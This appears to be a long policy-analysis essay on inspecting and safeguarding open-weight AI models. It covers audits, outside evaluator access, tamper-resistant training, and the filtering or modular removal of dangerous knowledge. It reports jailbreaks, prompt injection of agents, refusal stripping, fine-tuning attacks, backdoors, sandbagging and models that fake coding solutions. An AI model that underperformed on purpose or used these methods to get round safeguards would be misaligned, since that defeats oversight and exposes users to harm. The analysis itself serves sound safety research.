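Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case in which an interpretability tool provided a direct clue but the investigator still missed the behaviour. The model faked its solutions to programming problems, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Better investigators may make better use of such clues, so the tools could be more useful than the benchmark suggests.

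### What testers have found in leading open models

Outsiders found most of the faults they have reported in leading open models through ordinary use. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

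CAISI did not need to examine any model's weights to make these findings, and it ran the same comparisons on closed American models. But because DeepSeek's weights are open, anyone who suspects CAISI of favouring American companies can download the same model and repeat the tests.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported something closer to a hidden behaviour. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and added details that should have had no effect on the code. Without them, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request said that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have been responsible. Access to the weights therefore helped the testers trace the fault to the model, although they found it by sending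 requests and reading the answers.

A pattern like this might escape both kinds of search described so far, because it isn't a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response, and a tester who never mentioned Tibet would not see it. A large and varied group of testers is more likely to include someone who mentions Tibet.

The same findings provide little evidence about biological or cyber misuse. Political bias and insecure code mostly harm people who use a model in good faith. CAISI's result on malicious requests is more relevant, but attackers who have an open model's weights can usually remove its refusals anyway, so even a high score would not have shown that its safeguards were strong. A low score does show that they are weak even against people who do no further training.

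### What remains hidden when the data is secret

CrowdStrike could not establish why mentioning Tibet led to worse code. It suggested that DeepSeek might have trained the model to follow the Chinese government's line and accidentally made it worse at programming. Deliberate sabotage would be a much more serious explanation. The training data might help to show which explanation is right, but DeepSeek hasn't published it.

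Secret training data also makes it harder to judge what information a model lacks. If a developer says it removed dangerous biology from the training data, outsiders can ask the model about pathogens and see that it fails to answer, but they can't tell whether the filter missed documents whose contents might come out under different questioning. Casper and colleagues note that developers' documentation often leaves out even how much data they filtered. Secrecy also makes test results less reliable as evidence, because outsiders can't check whether the training data included the test questions.

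The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases more than the final weights of its OLMo models. It also publishes the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training, which researchers can use to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. The institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. With enough computing power, researchers can also remove suspicious documents, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. That would be a far better test of what caused the behaviour than anything they can do with the weights alone.

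Full openness has its own limits as evidence of safety. People can search trillions of words of training data for specific text, but they can't read it all. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, so the poison makes up a shrinking share of the data. A passage that OLMoTrace matches to a model's answer may not have influenced that answer. Outsiders also have to trust that the published data is what the developer used, unless somebody pays to repeat the training.

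The largest OLMo 3 model, from 2025, has 32 billion weights, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can't examine the models that raise the greatest concern as thoroughly as they can examine OLMo, and what they learn from a small model may not apply to a large one. OLMo is still valuable for developing ways to examine models, because researchers can check their findings against its training data.

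### How much assurance inspection gives

Inspection is much better at finding a fault than at showing that none exists. One working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, and anyone can confirm it by typing the trigger in. A clean scan only makes a backdoor less likely. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 backdoored models in its tests. If it missed the same share elsewhere, a clean scan would lower a 1 per cent chance of such a backdoor to about 0.12 per cent. That helps a company choosing a model for customer service, but it applies only to backdoors like the ones in the tests, and an attacker who has read Microsoft's paper can plant another kind.

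Several different inspections would reduce the risk further if each missed different things. At present they probably miss many of the same things, because researchers developed nearly all the methods on behaviours they had planted themselves by fine-tuning. Nobody knows how well the methods work on faults that arise by accident during the original training of a very large model, since there is no list of such faults to check the results against.

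Inspection gives the least assurance about what people could make a model do. No current method can list every ability a model's weights contain. Features show what was active on the passages researchers tried, so a missing feature doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Further training can also add knowledge that was never in the published weights, so even a perfect account of those weights would not describe every version someone might make. Developers therefore rely on worst-case tests, which measure what a model can do after hostile training.

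Internal examination might still make those tests more trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. If examiners learned to recognise deliberate underperformance from a model's internal activity, a poor score would be better evidence that the model really is weak.

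For now, inspection can refute a safety case more easily than it can establish one. If outsiders find a backdoor or a strange response to the word "Tibet", the developer must revise its claims. If they find nothing after a month, the developer can say that specific people looked for specific faults, using specific methods, and found none. That is worth including in a safety case, but it is far from enough to show that a leading open model is safe from severe misuse.

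A backdoor that examiners find can be hard to remove. Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research by Anthropic in which ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training that deliberately provoked bad behaviour made them harder to detect. A version of the model without the backdoor would protect only the people who install it. Tse and colleagues add that a large share of the products built on open weights rely on a few models, so one fault can spread to many companies that may not know which model they depend on.

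Announcing a backdoor can make unrepaired copies of the model more dangerous. Users need to know the trigger to protect themselves, but publishing it also tells attackers what to type into copies run by companies that never hear the announcement. Blocking the phrase helps, but variations may still work because triggers are often inexact.

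## Whether inspection requires publication

Examiners who find a backdoor in a closed model can tell the developer first, and the developer can repair the model for everyone before the fault becomes public. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A developer could therefore let chosen outsiders inspect its weights without publishing them, and so avoid a release it cannot reverse. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed an early version of this idea, in which developers would offer controlled, arm's-length use of their models, mainly through cloud services, instead of handing out software that runs on users' own machines.

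### How deep a private examination can go

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what different kinds of access let an examiner do. White-box access gives the examiner the model's weights, internal activity and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, so the examiner can use them to compute which words will break the model's safeguards instead of guessing. The examiner can also fine-tune the model to see what hostile training would bring out. "Outside-the-box" access, as the paper calls it, covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. An examiner can use these to check how the developer built the model and to aim tests at likely faults.

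Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access but usually little outside-the-box access. An invited examiner can have both, as the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game did, so a private examination can go deeper than a public one.

Examiners don't always need white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That position is reasonable for a closed model whose users can't alter it, but it is much weaker when a developer is considering publication, because publication would let outsiders do everything a white-box examiner can.

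Researchers often can't get more than black-box access through an ordinary commercial service. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing Bucknall and Trager (2023) and others, reports that companies' programming interfaces lack the depth and flexibility that much research needs. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build separate interfaces for researchers, which could offer deeper access without handing over the weights.

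How much an examiner learns depends on time and information about the model as well as the level of access. An examiner with the full weights for three days might well learn less than one with a chat window for three months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats information about the model and evaluation time as separate requirements, in line with the European Union's code of practice, which commits signatories to giving evaluators adequate resources.

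Private access also creates a security risk, because each person given access to the weights is another target for attackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring examiners to work on site and on company machines.

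### What outside examiners have received

Companies were already giving outsiders some access before 2026. OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In July 2025 it worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent with the US government's CAISI, which had received early access to the product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two unknown flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer systems it was using, succeeding in about half of attempts. OpenAI did not publish any weights for this testing.

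For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Separately, in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later in the year, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, which also produced findings. Nobody could have done these two exercises with downloaded weights, because they tested the companies' monitoring systems.

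The July attack on Hugging Face led AI companies to promise outside evaluators more access. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

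Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving independent evaluators access to its internal systems, starting with METR. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

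Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Outsiders are therefore less free to publish on one of the most important subjects for severe harm than on most others. Some of this restriction is justified, because a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker.

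OpenAI took longer and offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see partly trained versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as OpenAI told readers in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The individual agreements are narrower:

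- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.
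- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

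Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety employee OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. It is too early to judge the programme by its findings, because Apollo and Transluce are unlikely to finish their reports before 2027.

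### Training a model without holding it

Companies can also offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets outsiders alter a model without receiving its weights. Users of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, can supply training data, write their own training procedure and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes and so determines what it learns. Thinking Machines argues that such services provide most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor use, maintain safeguards and cut off users. The company has commercial interests on both sides, since it sells this service and also publishes weights.

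The claim is plausible for people who want to adapt a model. The winners of a US government cyber-defence contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and a security firm could do much the same with a hosted model. But the firm would have to send its data off its premises, which Hugging Face avoided in July by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Hosted fine-tuning is less useful to safety researchers. To find out how dangerous a model could become, they have to train it on material that looks just like an attacker's, so checks that stop attackers will also stop researchers unless the provider makes exceptions. A service that returns only the altered model's answers also doesn't show the model's internal activity, which Arditi and colleagues needed to find the simple pattern behind refusals. Thinking Machines itself says researchers know how shallow refusal training is only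 because they could study open weights. Another discovery it cites is that safety training mainly affects the first few fragments of an answer, so a model that begins by complying tends to continue.

### What the developer still controls

Private inspection is weak because the developer decides who inspects. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's open models as having "no company involvement". METR didn't need an invitation to evaluate the open models, and their developers had no say in the results.

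Invited examiners may hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank can't dismiss those examiners.

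Commercial ties can be a more obvious problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such relationships.

Still, invited examiners do publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026), which takes no payment for these reviews, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with a small sample. This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't show what a less established evaluator would do, or what examiners were not shown.

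Small teams also run out of time. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

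A large number of outside examiners could make up for having poorer access than a few invited ones. Suppose six invited examiners each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, independently of one another. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 per cent. If each outsider with a downloaded copy has only a 0.5 per cent chance, it would take about 126 of them to match that, and a thousand would have a 99 per cent chance. But this counts only people who actually look for faults, and as Heartbleed showed, there may be very few. More outsiders also won't help if the evidence is in the training records, because they have only the weights.

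Private programmes also exclude most of the world's researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how such programmes could avoid entrenching existing inequalities in AI research. The government institutes that OpenAI described working with are American and British, and a university in Nairobi has no obvious way to join them. With open weights, the university needs no permission, but it still needs hardware, which may exclude it just as effectively from work on the largest models.

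Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a private result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that repeatable tests matter alongside access. OpenAI deactivated the prototype involved in the July attack, so someone who doubted the investigators' account would need OpenAI's help to repeat the test on the same model. A developer can choose to keep retired models available to examiners, but it would have to maintain that access for years. Anyone who has saved the weights of an open model can repeat an experiment on it for as long as suitable hardware exists.

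| | Selected examiners, closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examiners | Usually a handful at each company | Anyone with the hardware, though few may look closely |
| Depth of access | Potentially weights, training data, code and staff; in practice, what the developer agrees to | All the weights, but usually not the training data or internal records |
| Independence | The developer chooses the examiners and can end their access | Examiners need no permission |
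| Replicability | Only while the developer keeps the model and allows tests | As long as somebody has a copy |
| Ability to stop misuse | The developer can filter, monitor, repair and withdraw the model | The developer can do very little about existing copies |

### Which benefits need publication

Most of the inspection relevant to severe misuse can be done without publishing the weights. Examiners can run worst-case tests, look for hidden aims and check what a developer filtered from its training data while the weights stay private. A careful developer would want this done before publishing them. Governments could also correct some faults in current programmes by giving examiners a legal right to enter, stay and publish their findings, much as bank regulators have. But such a law would not produce thousands of examiners, and each country would have to pass its own.

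Without publication, people no developer would invite could not inspect a model, and others could not check results long after the developer had lost interest. Publication is also the only way for a bank or a hospital to run on its own machines the same file that outsiders tested.

Safety research needs some models to be open, but not all. Researchers can develop a method on a published model that poses little danger, and invited examiners can then apply it to a dangerous one in private. The method may fail on the larger model, as some backdoor detectors do, but the examiners would discover that without anyone publishing the weights.

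All this assumes that the developer of a closed model lets examiners inspect it. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and offered no special access, METR could at most have tested its models as a customer.

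## Whether safeguards can survive in weights that anyone can alter

Neither public nor private inspection makes a dangerous model safe. A developer who wants to publish such a model has to build safeguards into the weights, because others can run the model without the developer's servers. Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but these safeguards have mostly failed when independent testers altered the weights. Preventing the model from learning that knowledge at all has held up much better, although the best evidence comes from small models and concerns only biology.

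### Refusals and the knowledge behind them

Refusal training is easy to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times used free software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and many people may have downloaded the models out of idle curiosity. But Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one technique at the end of May, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

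Some people have good reasons to want such models. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The numbers matter because malicious users no longer need any skill at altering models. They can use one that somebody else has already altered and posted.

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights. Suppose one model refuses a question about a virus that it could answer correctly, while another tries to answer and gets it wrong. The two may look equally safe through a chat window. But someone with the weights can remove the first model's refusal in minutes, whereas they would have to train the second in virology before it could help.

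### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make suppression harder to undo. In the best-known attempt, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated attacks. They began with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard. In each round, they simulated a short burst of hostile fine-tuning, measured how much dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. They also penalised changes that made the model worse at other tasks.

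In simplified notation, the program looks for weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × (average of *D*(attack(*θ*)) over many attacks) + *b* × *R*(*θ*).

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. *D* is small if the attacked model is still useless on the dangerous subject, and *R* is small if the unattacked model still does well on ordinary subjects. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts.

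The results depended heavily on the choice of *D*. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the safeguards held for the first few steps of the attack and then failed, a step being one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the run. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from training, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps, though they later claimed 5,000.

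*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the tests could break this defence and a similar one called RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the developers' model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. In two attack settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

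Tamirisa and colleagues' method also failed when testers changed only the random choices in the attack. Using different training software, altering the attack's settings slightly or rewording the test prompt also weakened one defence or the other. These changes take little ingenuity, and an attacker with a private copy can try as often as necessary. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). A test that reports an average, or a single run, can therefore make a weak safeguard look strong.

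Qi and colleagues thought that such defences might still make attacks harder in some cases and might improve. So far the improvement has been modest. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, but that the best one lasted only several hundred steps under independent attack. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

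*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added after the main training mostly failed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that recent safeguards make models somewhat safer but leave the harmful knowledge from their original training in place. Even a defence that withstood every kind of fine-tuning might not be enough, because people who run their own copies of a model have cheaper ways to manipulate it, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues.

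### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If dangerous knowledge is hard to suppress, a developer might do better to keep it out of the model from the start. The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, mainly varying whether, and how strictly, they filtered dangerous biology out of the training text.

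The filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms that another AI model collected from 24,453 papers on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Over 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each one is about a dangerous subject or ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model itself. The researchers also tried skipping the second stage and removing every document the word search caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training.

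Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion word fragments. The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and showed no overall loss on tests of subjects other than biology.

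The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on papers about dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million word fragments, which took roughly 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with safeguards added afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead, the added safeguards soon stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing more about dangerous biology. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own notes would probably not restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

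Filtering failed as a safeguard when somebody gave the models the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still reason about text they had never seen. Any attacker who connects such a model to a search engine can exploit this weakness.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, helped with this problem. Models with both defences did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about dangerous biology, but this didn't help much and often raised the models' scores on the test.

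*Deep Ignorance* points out that an attacker who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. This is reassuring when a single abstract contains the answer, but less so when the attacker needs help combining fifty papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their field's literature better than novices do. A model that knows little about pathogens may likewise be bad at finding and using the right papers, though the team knew of no direct test of this in large models.

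The study has other limits. Its models were less capable than other open models of the same size, and the researchers never trained them to act as chatbots or agents. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts, whereas someone making a weapon would need help with planning, equipment and failed experiments.

### Why the results of filtering differ

Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on dangerous questions, compared with 33.7 per cent for an unfiltered model. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. The unfiltered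 model knew little about these subjects, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for future work. Such resistance matters less to Anthropic than it would to a company that publishes weights.

OpenAI's gpt-oss gives more reason for doubt. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that it had filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Casper and colleagues report that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found the filtering ineffective.

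One possible explanation for the difference is that the filters differed. OpenAI did not publish the details of its filter, so outsiders can't tell whether it was much narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they prepare their data.

Larger models may need stricter filtering, though Casper and colleagues consider this an open question. If a filter catches 98 per cent of 100,000 dangerous documents, the 2,000 it misses might teach a small model very little, but larger models usually learn more from each example. A stricter filter also removes more harmless text. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of dangerous documents only at a setting where more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

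It is also hard to know in advance whether a filter will work. One classifier in Anthropic's study was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real data, the model was slightly better at answering dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after paying to train the whole model.

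The most important explanation may be that researchers have tried to remove different things. Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge that a model could get only from a small set of documents. It works badly on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, because a model doesn't need specialised facts to be rude. Two research groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests.

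Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work well when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but usually doesn't when it removes only one niche topic. Presumably a model that knows the rest of the field can quickly fill in a small gap. A developer who wants a durable safeguard may therefore have to remove useful knowledge too.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

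Filtering depends on labelling every dangerous document correctly, which nobody can do for trillions of words. Some researchers instead let the model learn from the dangerous material, steer what it learns from that material into one part of the network, and then delete that part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. During training, passages labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For passages clearly about something else, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Passages with uncertain labels could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

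The method tolerates labelling errors because it partly reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology passages also change mostly those weights. When a filter misses the same passages, their contents spread through the whole model instead.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary one:

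| How the researchers removed biology | Word fragments needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning, a form of further training meant to erase knowledge | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to reserved weights and deleting them | 92 million |

The new method resisted retraining as well as the strict filter did, and it damaged the model's other knowledge less. It took about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. That is a small increase, but the network was tiny by current standards, and the figure may not hold for large models.

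Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further by adding a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be kept or removed, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering at every size they tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The difference between models with and without a subject grew with model size.

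The method did especially well when the researchers left half the data unlabelled. They measured how well each model predicted text from the removed subjects, then found when an ordinary model reached the same score during its training. An ordinary model matched the filtered model 85 per cent of the way through training, and the model with removable modules 60 per cent of the way through. Even a model at the 60 per cent level is far from ignorant of the removed subjects, although a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing how scientists write. The measure doesn't show how much help either model could give someone in a laboratory.

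The tampering tests were also limited. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million word fragments of training text, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability, even from filtered models. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

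A developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted scientists as a monitored service. That would preserve most of the benefits of both kinds of release. But the module would be worth stealing, because anyone who obtained it could presumably attach it to the public weights and immediately restore the missing ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

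### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

The dangerous parts of biology consist largely of particular facts and laboratory methods, found in a fairly small number of specialised papers. A model can write software, translate contracts and teach school biology without them, and most users never ask how to alter a virus. Leaving this material out would still make a model somewhat less useful to vaccine researchers.

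The skills of an attacker and an ordinary programmer are much harder to separate. To find a flaw in a program, someone has to understand what the code does, think of inputs its author didn't expect, and work out what would happen. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, just by training it to program well. Casper and colleagues list cyber attack and defence as an example of abilities that filtering may not be able to separate.

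A developer's precautions may sometimes have only a limited effect on a model's abilities. If Moonshot's figures are right, the precautions it took with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which included removing cybersecurity data, reduced the number of problems the model solved on one cyber test by only about a tenth.

Roland and colleagues trained the removable cybersecurity module on academic papers about the subject, while the rest of the model still learned from mainstream programming code. Their result shows that a developer can remove much of what a model learned from those papers, but they didn't test whether the model could still break into a computer afterward.

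Many defenders would not want even a perfect separation. Closed models were useless to Hugging Face's security team in July 2026 because they refused to discuss attacks, and a model that knew nothing about attacks would have been just as useless.

A more capable model might also infer what its developers filtered out of its training data. Some research suggests that language models can combine scattered pieces of information into general knowledge that no single document contains. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from filtered data.

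The risk is probably greater for hacking than for biology. An AI agent can write an attack, run it against a copy of the target, read the error message and try again, thousands of times a day, and so learn things that weren't in its training data. In biology, reasoning alone can't reveal the result of an experiment. A model that has never read how long a certain virus survives on steel can make an educated guess, but somebody has to measure it or find the paper. This difference between the two fields will shrink as agents get better at finding papers and advising people on experiments.

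O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He thinks developers of open models need a way to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous knowledge even when someone supplies it, and that this will take new science rather than more of the known techniques. His warning carries some weight because he has good reason to promote filtering.

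### What a durable safeguard costs an attacker

No safeguard in published weights can be permanent, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can teach a model anything. Qi and colleagues therefore call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or significantly harder. They compare this with the certification of safes. One common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use the rating to judge which burglars are a threat, though it doesn't guarantee that the safe will never be opened.

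A claim that a model's safeguards resist tampering should specify the attacker's skill, tools and budget. The upper limit on that budget is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who could spend a large fraction of that amount, since they could build their own model without safeguards.

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran on two chips for 17 hours, which would cost $136 at an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour. The original training used about 1,800 times as much text, so training the model from scratch would cost about $245,000 at the same cost per word fragment. By this rough estimate, the safeguard withstood an attack costing about 0.06% as much as a new model. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the attacker spent $1,000 or $10,000 on computing, and *Deep Ignorance* says that the attack's 10,000 steps are not a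 large amount.

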